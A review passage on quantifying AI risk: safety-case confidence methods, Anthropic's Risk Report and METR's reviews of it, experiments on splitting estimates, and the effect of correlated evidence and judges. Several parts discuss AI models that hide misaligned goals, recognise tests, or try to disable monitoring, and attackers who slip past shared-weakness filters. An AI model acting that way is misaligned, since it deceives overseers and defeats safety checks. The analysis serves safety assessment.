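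Some methods fall between a verdict in words and a single probability. One counts defeaters, so "6|8" means the writers have resolved six of the eight doubts they identified. The count is easy to check, but it gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one, and a team can raise it by listing doubts that are easy to resolve. Another method, in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), passes separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty up the argument. This distinguishes an untested claim from one with strong evidence on both sides, whereas both could get a probability of 0.5. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such methods a poor fit for Assurance 2.0, because assessors should settle the evidence against a claim before they calculate anything.

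More basically, the argument may be poor before anyone attaches numbers to it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the safety cases that AI alignment researchers have proposed. It argues that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the case. The AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished system is safe because its developers tested it and found no serious problem.

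They also find a flaw in the cyber safety case that Barrett and colleagues started from. The case cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without explaining why that evidence is enough. The seven-day fragment supplies some of the missing reasoning. But it concerns what happens after an attack, so no calculation on it would account for training decisions that made the system less capable of attacks.

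Feakins and colleagues list assessing confidence as a normal part of safety cases. Their criticism implies that developers should identify hazards and design against them from the beginning, and only then ask how confident anyone should be in the result.

Decision-makers also have to understand the case well enough to act on it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* proposes that they show they can explain, reason with, predict from, challenge and revise the argument, and that they list what they don't understand. An executive who receives only a confidence figure, such as "95 percent", could do none of this. The proposal includes tests for these abilities, but they have not yet been tried on decision-makers.

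### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses the risks from the company's AI models. The part on misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model might act against its developers' intentions, has eight main claims. Anthropic grades most of them in words. For example, it judges models "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and harm from some kinds of misalignment "likely to be mitigated". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's guide on the forum LessWrong, describes this threat model as the most formal in the report.

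Anthropic goes from these claims to assessments of particular routes to harm, then to the limitations of its evidence, and finally to an overall verdict that the risk was "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, notes that the previous report's verdict was "very low".

The claims fit together in ways that resemble Bloomfield and Rushby's rules. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment that is pervasive but still unknown is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it:

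- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely".
- Experience with training processes designed to be adversarial suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely".
- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training of the current models produced it.
- The alignment assessment of the current models makes it "unlikely".

The parent claim has a stronger grade than any of its subclaims, as in a diversity argument. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 10 percent and "somewhat unlikely" means 30 percent. If the four lines of evidence fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1, or less than 1 in 1,000. Under the containment rule, the remaining doubt is 10 percent. Grading the parent "very unlikely" therefore requires the four lines to have at least partly separate weaknesses. They might not, because a model that hides its goals well could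 pass the alignment assessment, and earlier models could have done the same.

Claim 6, that catastrophic harm from this kind of misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated", forms a chain with Claim 3, because the harm requires both the misalignment and a failure to contain it. Claim 7, that the threat modelling is sufficient, works like a side-claim. If Anthropic has missed an important route to catastrophe, the verdict may be wrong even if all the other claims are true.

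METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the assessment in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives the reviewers' best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

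The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact parts of it, but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

METR and Anthropic agree on the overall risk grade but disagree about what supports it. If METR is right, the grade rests mostly on the claim that the models lack strong covert capabilities, so more capable models could raise the risk even if Anthropic's evidence about alignment and safeguards stayed as good as it is now. Neither a one-word grade nor a single probability would show this dependence.

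METR had access to much more private information for a second review, which covered the section on AI systems that automate AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

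## Whether splitting an estimate makes it more accurate

A formula that multiplies component judgments also multiplies their errors. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, give the example of two components that are each 20 percent too high. Their product is 44 percent too high, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one component is 20 percent too low, the errors nearly cancel and the product is 4 percent too low. Whether splitting helps therefore depends on how well people judge the parts compared with the whole, and on whether the errors in the parts tend to be in the same direction.

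### How the errors combine

Errors in a product are easiest to track on a logarithmic scale, where they add. Suppose the error is the natural logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value. A perfect estimate then has an error of 0, and an estimate that is about 35 percent too high has an error of 0.3. If n components have errors with standard deviation s, and the errors of any two components have correlation r, the error of the product has a standard deviation of

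s × √(n + n(n − 1)r)

For six components with a standard deviation of 0.3 each, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the product's error | As a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 6.0 |

Someone who overrates AI in general will probably overrate it at every step, so a correlation of 0 is optimistic.

Suppose a direct judgment of a risk has an error with a standard deviation of 1 on a natural log scale, which is a factor of about 2.7. Multiplying six components with independent errors gives a more accurate estimate only if each error has a standard deviation below 1/√6, or 0.41, so people would have to judge each part about two and a half times as accurately as the whole. If the errors are fully correlated, the limit falls to 1/6, or 0.17, and people would have to judge each part six times as accurately.

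Adding estimates leads to smaller percentage errors than multiplying them. If two equal amounts have independent errors of 30 percent, their total has an error of about 21 percent. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a guide for forecasters, warns that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors. It recommends splitting an estimate only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole.

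Errors can also average out when an analyst splits a probability by cases, using the law of total probability. Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, derived an expression for the random error of a recombined probability and compared it with the error of a direct one. A simple example shows what such a comparison depends on. Suppose a new safety law passes with probability b, and the probability of a serious incident is a₁ if it passes and a₂ if it does not. If the three judgments have independent errors with the same standard deviation s, the overall probability has an error of roughly

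s × √(b² + (1 − b)² + (a₁ − a₂)²)

If b is 0.5 and the two conditional probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, the combined estimate's error is 27 percent smaller than s, so splitting is more accurate than a direct judgment with error s. If the conditional probabilities are 0.05 and 0.95, the error is 14 percent larger than s, because the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the law passes and an error in b carries over nearly in full to the combined estimate.

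Accuracy therefore depends on the choice of cases, which Andradòttir and Bier (1998) modelled in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis*. They found that when people know the probabilities of the cases fairly precisely, the results resemble those for stratified sampling, where a pollster tries to form groups that differ from one another but have similar members. In the example, if the error in b is only a third of s, even the sharply different cases give an error 23 percent smaller than s. A chain like Carlsmith's doesn't get this benefit because it multiplies its premises without averaging anything.

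### Polaroid film, postcards and wheat

The best-known experiments on splitting use quantities that researchers can look up. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon tested 151 Wharton School students on up to five questions, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half of each class answered directly. The others estimated parts, such as the share of families that owned a camera and the number of packs each Polaroid owner used. The people who split the questions did not know the answers.

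Armstrong and his colleagues scored each estimate by dividing the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A perfect estimate scores 1, and if the true value is 10, estimates of 2 and 50 both score 5. The researchers made 13 comparisons between split and unsplit versions across three groups of students. The split version had the worse median score in only one comparison and was significantly better in nine.

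The gains were largest on the questions that students knew least about. For the number of families in the United States, the median error was a factor of between 1.2 and 1.4 in both versions. For pounds of tobacco produced, 64 percent of the direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 percent of the split ones. But each comparison had only about 25 students per version, and the results were noisy. The median error for direct tobacco estimates was a factor of 103 in one group and 9 in another.

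The hardest question concerned a radio contest in which Philadelphia high schools competed to send in the most handwritten postcards. Splitting reduced the median error from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148 in one group, and from a factor of 351 to a factor of 185 in another. The estimates improved greatly but were still useless. One of the parts was the number of cards the average participant wrote, which is not much easier to guess than the total. The true total was 66.5 million. The original article mistakenly printed 66.5 billion, and according to MacGregor and Armstrong, later papers repeated the error.

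MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a similar experiment in 1988. MacGregor and Armstrong later picked out the six of its 16 questions that had very large answers on which people disagreed widely, such as the number of cigarettes or the amount of gasoline. On these, the group's average direct estimate was typically off by a factor of 99, and its average split estimate by a factor of 3. On five questions with smaller answers and closer agreement, such as the number of physicians, splitting slightly increased the typical error, from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

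They had sorted these questions after they had the results, so they tested the pattern in a new experiment with 280 people and 1,078 estimates. They randomly assigned people to answer directly or in parts. The table gives the average error factor for each question.

| Question | True answer | Direct | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
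| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
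| Bushels of wheat produced per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting gave better estimates for five of the six large quantities, although only the differences for area, car accidents and wheat were statistically significant. It gave worse estimates for three of the four small quantities.

MacGregor and Armstrong describe splitting as roughly a 20-fold improvement on the large quantities, but this overstates the gain. They subtracted one error factor from the other for each question, and the median difference was 19.78. Dividing the direct error by the split error is a better comparison, and it gives a median of about 4. They also report that splitting increased errors on the small quantities by 458 percent. When compared as ratios, the split errors there were on average about one and a half times as large as the direct ones.

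Splitting can fail when the parts are also hard to estimate, as in the question about Argentine immigrants. The typical estimate of one part, the US population, was off by a factor of about two, and people disagreed about the parts as much as about the total.

Splitting prevented some enormous mistakes but did not make people precise. Over all ten questions, 10.9 percent of the direct estimates and 9.0 percent of the split ones were within 10 percent of the truth. Participants had expected 38.9 and 32.6 percent to be that close. People who split their estimates were slightly less overconfident, mainly because they expected fewer of them to be accurate.

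MacGregor and Armstrong recommend a trial run with about 20 people before relying on a split estimate. They advise using direct estimates if those agree with one another more closely than the recombined ones do. A team that models AI risk could easily run such a trial, although a panel can agree on a wrong answer.

### From quantities to probabilities

Splitting seems to prevent the huge errors that are possible when estimating large quantities. Many probabilities leave much less room for error. If the correct probability is 0.5, an estimate can be at most twice the correct value.

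Splitting forecasts into parts did not make them more accurate in the experiment closest to multiplying the premises of a risk argument. In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988), 36 people forecast real events, some of them compound. For the compound events, participants estimated the probability directly and also gave the separate and conditional probabilities from which the researchers calculated it. The calculated forecasts were no better calibrated than the direct ones, and no better at distinguishing events that happened from those that did not.

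A likely reason is that the parts were no easier to forecast than the whole. Participants forecast compound events about as well as simple ones, which surprised the researchers and left little for splitting to improve. The study was small and its participants were untrained, but it shows that adding events to a question does not always make it harder. Of the 36 participants, 29 were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds, which is a reason to ask for probabilities when collecting component judgments.

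Splitting by cases has done better. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions in two experiments. They judged the probability of each answer directly, or judged it once assuming a related statement was true and once assuming it was false. The researchers then combined these conditional probabilities. The combined probabilities were more accurate than the direct ones on a quadratic score similar to the Brier score, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire.

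The paper attributes the improvement to a reduction in random errors and overly extreme answers. Suppose a student, asked directly, gives an answer a 95 percent chance of being correct. The student then considers a related statement and gives it a 60 percent chance of being true. The student thinks the answer has a 95 percent chance of being correct if the statement is true and a 60 percent chance if it is false. The combined probability is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.81. If such answers are correct 80 percent of the time, the average Brier score improves from 0.183 to 0.160.

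This is good evidence for splitting ordinary questions by cases, but not for multiplying the probabilities of a chain of premises. Averaging moves the result towards the middle, whereas each additional factor in a chain moves it towards zero. Averaging could also make an estimate less accurate if the right answer is extreme, as it may be for a rare disaster.

Other experiments ask people for a probability distribution over a quantity instead of a single number. MacGregor and Armstrong report that in one of these, by Hora, Dodd and Hora in 1993, splitting gave more accurate results for three quantities with answers of at least eight digits, including a drugstore chain's sales in Hawaii. That supports MacGregor and Armstrong's finding about large quantities more than it supports splitting the probability of an event. In another experiment, by Henrion, Fischer and Mullin in the same year, participants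 said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. Splitting relies on this, but people can find a question easy and still get it wrong.

### When the whole and the parts disagree

People who estimate both a risk and its parts often contradict themselves. Kokotajlo, for example, put the overall risk well above the product of the probabilities he gave his premises. An analyst can correct such answers by moving each person's probabilities to the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability before pooling them with other people's.

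In the simplest case, replacing inconsistent answers with the nearest consistent ones always improves the total score. Suppose an expert gives an event a 0.7 chance of happening and, in answer to a separate question, a 0.5 chance of not happening. The nearest answers that sum to 1 are 0.6 and 0.4. This change lowers the sum of the squared errors by 0.02 either way, from 0.34 to 0.32 if the event happens and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it does not. An individual answer can still get worse. If the event happens, 0.7 was a better answer to the first question than 0.6.

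The correction uses no information about the world, so it leaves answers that are consistent but wrong unchanged. For example, it would not adjust the answers of an expert who gives an event a 0.001 chance of happening and a 0.999 chance of not happening, even if the true chance is 1 in 10. Wright and colleagues found that people's consistency, coherence and accuracy were not closely related, so consistency may not be a good reason to give an expert more weight.

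For a split estimate, the analyst also has to decide how much to trust each answer. Suppose an expert gives two stages probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.12, but puts the overall risk at 0.3. If the analyst adjusts all three figures so that the two stages multiply to the overall risk, while keeping the sum of the squared changes as small as possible, the overall risk becomes about 0.16. Measuring the changes on a logarithmic scale instead gives 0.22. Both figures are equally logical, and the choice of scale implies a view about which errors are likely.

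People who reconcile such conflicts themselves seem to compromise. In a 1991 experiment that MacGregor and Armstrong describe, people estimated the same quantity by two methods, and their revised estimates generally fell between the first two.

### Groups that build Bayesian networks

Most of these experiments gave people a ready-made list of parts, but in a real risk analysis someone also has to choose the structure. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) describes software that helps groups of beginners build a Bayesian network together. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded it as part of a programme to improve analysts' reasoning. The analysts follow a Delphi-style process, a facilitator assembles the group's network, and the software drafts explanations for the final report.

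One of the training problems shows the kind of reasoning BARD supports. A swimmer tests positive for performance-enhancing drugs. One percent of swimmers take these drugs, and the test catches 95 percent of those who do but also gives a positive result for 2 percent of those who do not. The probability that she cheated is then 32 percent, and a positive second sample raises it to 96 percent. Her doctor then confirms that she was taking an approved medicine that can trigger the test. Because the medicine could explain both results, the probability drops to 49 percent.

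Nicholson and colleagues summarise two trials. The first tested individuals on three problems that each contained a tempting fallacy. Each problem had a correct solution, which a network of seven yes-or-no variables could reproduce. Twenty-nine people used a version of BARD without the group features, while a control group of 30 had general training in reasoning and ordinary office software. Graders who did not know which group had written each report scored the BARD reports substantially higher, both overall and on the numerical questions.

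The second trial lasted five weeks. It compared groups of up to eight analysts, who used BARD and had a facilitator, with individuals who used Google's office tools and established pen-and-paper methods for probability problems. The BARD groups wrote significantly better reports on all three problems. However, Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that the design cannot separate the benefit of the software from the benefit of working in a group. They lacked the resources for a third condition in which groups worked without BARD. People working alone also dropped out at a higher rate. Of the 198 people who started in BARD groups, 145 took part in all five weeks, compared with 23 of the 44 who worked alone.

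BARD also includes a report template, which early testing had shown to improve people's reports, so some of the advantage may come from better writing instead of better reasoning. This objection applies less to the scores for numerical questions in the first trial, which are the strongest evidence that building a network helps.

These trials show that beginners can combine information better with a network than without one. They provide little evidence about whether the beginners' own probabilities are accurate. The swimmer problem supplies the test's error rates and the share of swimmers who cheat, but someone building a network for AI risk has to guess the equivalent numbers. The trials therefore support using a formula to combine information, much as the research on PIP and on statistical prediction does.

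### Language models that split questions

Language models make larger tests possible because they can answer hundreds of forecasting questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used 500 questions about events in late 2025, such as court cases, regulations and economic figures. An AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each question, chosen because their answers would be informative. OpenAI's GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the results alongside the original research and gave a final probability.

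With the subquestions, the Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the questions, the version with subquestions did better 94.4 percent of the time. They call the improvement significant, though that figure is just below the usual 95 percent standard.

The improvement may not come from splitting. The version with subquestions had more research to draw on, and most of the extra research took place two days later, when more news was available. Gemini 3 Pro also combined the answers without a formula and could ignore any subforecast it found unhelpful, so its final forecast was still a direct judgment, made with more information.

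The components of the Brier score suggest another explanation, because all of the improvement came from calibration. Miscalibration fell from 0.026 to 0.008, while the component that measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that did not worsened from 0.091 to 0.083. The models in this study generally gave events too high a probability, with averages between 37 and 42 percent when only 29 percent of the events happened. A simple adjustment to the final forecasts might have achieved as much without any subquestions. In the Metaculus analyses, recalibration alone improved the bots' scores by 0.016.

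A cleaner test would give two copies of the same model the same research and computing time. One copy would forecast directly, and the other would give conditional probabilities for a fixed set of stages, which a program would multiply. The researchers could also ask the second copy for a direct forecast in a separate session, to see whether the multiplied forecast adds anything to it.

### A forum review and its critics

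*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a forum post, asks whether multiplying conditional probabilities improves forecasts of yes-or-no events. Its main evidence is a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who were surprised at how little research the previous 25 years had produced. Researchers had compared split forecasts with a control group's direct ones in only a few cases, and some of those comparisons favoured splitting. For example, people extended a series of past figures more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. But the post points out that this is very different from multiplying probabilities.

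Lawrence and colleagues also pass on a warning that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar or more complicated than the whole, or if answering many questions tires people. Fatigue is a realistic concern in SaferAI's ransomware study, where each human expert gave 50 best guesses.

One commenter objected that the evidence against splitting was just as weak as the evidence for it. The writer agreed and renamed the post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, but still considered arguments like Yudkowsky's decent evidence against multiplying. The new title is fairer, but neither version discusses the experiment by Wright and colleagues, which addresses the question directly.

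Another commenter pointed to sports betting. A team can win the World Cup only by getting through a series of matches, so it seems natural to estimate its chances in each match and multiply them. The conditions here favour splitting, because the rules of the tournament fix the stages and bookmakers have thousands of past matches from which to estimate each one. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no fixed stages and no comparable record of past cases.

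A third objection was that people who split a question also think about it for longer, so even positive results may only show the value of effort. This applies to the results from Bosse and colleagues, whose split forecasts had more research behind them. It matters less for the almanac experiments, because extra thought made the estimates of some small quantities worse. Another comment warned that a list of parts written by someone else may use up time that forecasters would have spent on the considerations they find most useful.

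The post proposes settling the question by having four forecasters make 70 forecasts in total, some split and some direct. At 20 minutes per forecast, this would take less than six hours each. Seventy forecasts would probably be far too few. In the language-model study, the uncertainty around the scores implies that a single question's Brier score has a standard deviation of about 0.22. With 35 questions in each group, the groups' average scores would need to differ by about 0.1 to be distinguishable from chance. Bosse and colleagues found a difference of 0.009. Having people forecast the same questions both ways would help, but a convincing experiment would still need hundreds of questions.

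### How close these tasks come to an AI catastrophe

AI catastrophe seems well suited to splitting in one respect, because its probability is uncertain and possibly very small. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to overestimate very small numbers, just as they underestimate very large ones. Their example is the chance that an American will die of botulism in the next year, which they put at 1 in 100 million. If the estimate is split into a chain of stages, an expert doesn't have to judge such a small number directly. But MacGregor and Armstrong never tested small probabilities, and their other results don't show whether a chain would correct the error or replace it with a different one.

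Researchers could test this with rare causes of death and industrial accidents that have good records. They would need to score each answer by how many times too high or too low it was, as the almanac experiments did, because mistakes about rare events barely change the Brier score. Someone who says 1 in 100 when the true chance is 1 in 10,000 worsens their Brier score by about 0.0001 on average, roughly a ninetieth of the improvement from the language models' subquestions. An experiment on ordinary forecasting questions could therefore find a clear gain from splitting without showing whether splitting reduces hundredfold errors like this one.

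Even a successful test on botulism would not address what makes an AI catastrophe hard to split. A list of stages towards a catastrophe can leave something out, whereas the number of packs of film used is, by definition, the number of people who use film times the average number of packs each uses. Researchers could also check the parts of a botulism estimate against records of past deaths, but AI catastrophes have no such record. The ransomware models are closer to the AI case, but ransomware attacks are common, and nobody has yet compared the models with direct estimates.

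For now, an analyst has to decide for each part whether splitting it off is worthwhile. A laboratory can measure how often a model's safeguards fail under a given attack, so separating that question replaces a guess with data. But an analyst who divided the chance that society regains control after a trillion-dollar disaster into the responses of governments, companies and the public would have three guesses about events that nobody has observed. Unless experts can judge those better than the original question, the extra stages will only add to the error.

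## Errors from treating dependent parts as independent

Even accurate judgments of the parts give a wrong total if the formula treats dependent parts as independent. Carlsmith's six figures for power-seeking AI (65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent) multiply to 5.1 percent. This product is correct if each figure is the correct probability of its premise given that the earlier premises are true. If each figure is instead the probability of its premise judged on its own, the total could be anywhere from 0 to 40 percent (the Fréchet bounds). It is 0 if the two 40 percent premises are never true together. It is 40 percent if those two are always true together and the other four are true whenever they are.

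### Safeguards with a shared weakness

Suppose an AI company puts one filter on what users send to a model and another on what the model sends back, and each filter misses 1 percent of attacks. If the filters fail independently, an attack gets past both with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent. But if both filters run on the same language model, a disguised attack that gets past one may well get past the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Paté-Cornell gives the example of floods and earthquakes, which can hit every component of a system at once, and says that backup systems are effective only if their failures are as independent as possible.

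The beta-factor model, a standard tool in nuclear safety, is a simple way to include a common cause. It assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables all the components together, and that the rest are independent. If each of two components fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about 0.11 percent. That is about 11 times the figure for independent filters, even though 90 percent of each filter's failures are independent of the other filter.

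Adding a third filter with the same weakness lowers the probability only from 0.108 to 0.100 percent. If the filters failed independently, a third would cut it a hundredfold. Keeping two filters and halving β lowers the probability to 0.059 percent, so the company gains more from making its two filters less alike than from adding another similar one.

The company can estimate the overlap by running every attack that gets past the first filter against the second. If the filters are independent, about 1 percent of those attacks will also get past the second, compared with 10.8 percent in the example. Real attackers may succeed more often than this test suggests because they don't pick attacks at random. Touzet and colleagues point out that an attacker learns from the first 100 failures, so a model that treats the attempts as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach.

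Dependence matters much less when a single failure is enough to cause harm. If the two filters covered different entrances, the probability that at least one failed would be 1.99 percent if they failed independently and 1.89 percent with the shared cause.

### Ten reports or one report ten times

Suppose ten reports each have a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the hypothesis that an AI model is dangerous. If the reports are conditionally independent, their ratios multiply to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If nine of them only repeat the first, the combined ratio is 2 to 1. An assessor who started with odds of 1 to 100 would put the probability of danger at 91 percent in the first case and 2 percent in the second.

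Most real evidence falls between these extremes. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, worked out likelihood ratios for several kinds of courtroom testimony. If two witnesses report the same event and the first is credible, the second adds little. The second witness may also report a different event that the first report already made likely. For example, if one witness saw the defendant at the scene, another who found the defendant's coat there adds little.

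A second report of the same event still helps if the first might be mistaken. Suppose a dangerous model has a 60 percent chance of trying to disable its monitoring during a test, and a safe model has a 10 percent chance. Two reviewers read the logs separately. Each reports an attempt with probability 0.9 if there was one and 0.1 if there was not. One report has a likelihood ratio of

(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 3.2

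Multiplying the ratios for both reviewers would give 10.4. But both are describing the same possible event, and the correct ratio for the two reports together is

(0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.1²) / (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1²) = 5.4

Adding reviewers could never raise the ratio above 6, because the attempt itself, even if known for certain to have happened, is only six times as likely with a dangerous model. Multiplying separate ratios can also understate the evidence, since Schum and Martin note that one piece of testimony can make a later piece more informative than it would be alone.

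Their experiments suggest that people handle redundancy badly when they judge a large body of evidence as a whole. Participants counted redundant testimony twice and sometimes treated contradictory testimony as if it agreed. These errors disappeared when participants judged the finer logical details of the same evidence.

That supports splitting the judgment, but only if the questions ask about the overlap between reports. A judge who rated each report in isolation would give full weight to every repetition, and the computer would multiply all the ratings. Renooij (2016) notes in *Evidence Evaluation* that analysts often assume conditional independence in this way when they combine evidence. Edwards's team avoided the problem in its simulated war by keeping the reports largely unrelated.

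### Two arguments for one safety claim

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a Bayesian network to study how much a second, different argument adds to the support for a safety claim. The claim they examine is that a piece of safety software fails less than once in 1,000 uses. One argument is that the software has passed thousands of tests without a failure. The other is verification, a formal check that the program matches its written specification.

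Tests are useless if the oracle that checks the software's outputs misses failures, and verification is useless if the specification is wrong. Doubts about the oracle and the specification are related because a wrong specification can also lead to a wrong oracle, as in Bloomfield and Rushby's example. Littlewood and Wright pessimistically assume that software always passes its tests if the oracle is wrong and always passes verification if the specification is wrong.

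In one example, each of two arguments alone leaves a 12 percent doubt about a claim, and using both reduces the doubt to 4.5 percent. Multiplying the two doubts as if they were independent would give 1.4 percent, less than a third of the correct figure.

Another example shows how much the relation between doubts matters. An expert thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the specification is wrong, and the software passes both verification and 4,602 tests. If the expert is sure that the oracle would be right even with a wrong specification, the remaining doubt about the claim is 0.022 percent. If the expert is sure that the oracle would be wrong too, the doubt is 9.8 percent, more than 400 times as high.

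#### When good news lowers confidence

Favourable evidence can even make the claim less credible. In one case, the expert expects the software to fail about 4 times in 10,000 uses, so 17,921 tests should produce about seven failures, but they produce none. The software may be better than expected, but the oracle may also be missing failures. The expert's doubt about the oracle rises from 0.6 to 47 percent. Since a wrong oracle also makes a wrong specification and worse software more likely, confidence in the claim falls from 99.6 to 66.8 percent.

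In another case, each argument raises confidence on its own, but adding verification to the tests lowers it:

| | Without verification | After passing verification |
|---|---|---|
| Without tests | 80.0% | 96.6% |
| After 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% | 96.7% |

The expert in this example is almost certain that the specification is correct, but gives the software only about a 1 percent chance of never failing. Imperfect software almost never passes verification against a correct specification, but any software passes against a wrong one. A pass is therefore more than 100 times as likely if the specification is wrong, and it raises the expert's probability of a wrong specification from 0.04 to 3.7 percent. A wrong specification would probably mean a wrong oracle too, so the successful tests also become much weaker evidence.

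Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts hold beliefs this extreme, and their pessimistic assumptions may exaggerate the effect. They also found no case in which adding successful tests to a successful verification lowered confidence. The reasoning is still sound, because if an AI model passes every safety test when its assessors expected several failures, they should consider whether the tests are faulty or the model recognised that it was being tested. A formula that multiplies doubts can't represent this suspicion, because every additional pass raises the confidence it calculates.

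### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Judges can also depend on one another, for example because they have read the same papers. Suppose n judges estimate the same quantity. Each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The average of their estimates then has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent judges has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

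m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As the number of judges n grows, the equivalent number of independent judges m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it, where r is the correlation between the judges' errors. This is because averaging removes the judges' individual errors but leaves the error they share. Clemen and Winkler (1985) report this result in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and call such upper bounds "remarkably low".

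| Correlation between errors | 5 judges | 20 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, the smallest group would provide as much information as 7.9 independent experts, and the largest as much as 9.5. Nobody knows the real correlation, because measuring it requires questions with known answers.

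The formula assumes that all judges are equally good and that every pair is equally correlated. When these assumptions fail, an analyst can do better by giving more weight to the better or more independent judges, but only if the analyst can identify them.

### Panels of language models

Researchers can measure the shared errors of language models by having them answer thousands of questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On questions with three wrong options, random choices would agree a third of the time. Models agreed substantially more often than that, especially if they came from the same developer or were both accurate. Replacing weak models with better ones could therefore make a panel less independent.

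*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for dependent judges to a panel of nine models from seven developers. For the three reasoning tasks in the table, the correct answer was the one that most of 100 human raters chose. In the last task, the models picked the better of two chatbot replies.

| Task | Independent judges the panel is worth | Panel accuracy | Best single model | Predicted accuracy if independent |
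|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better reply | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

In the first task, the average correlation between errors was 0.391, so even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. This correlation also makes a unanimous panel much weaker evidence than it appears. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent.

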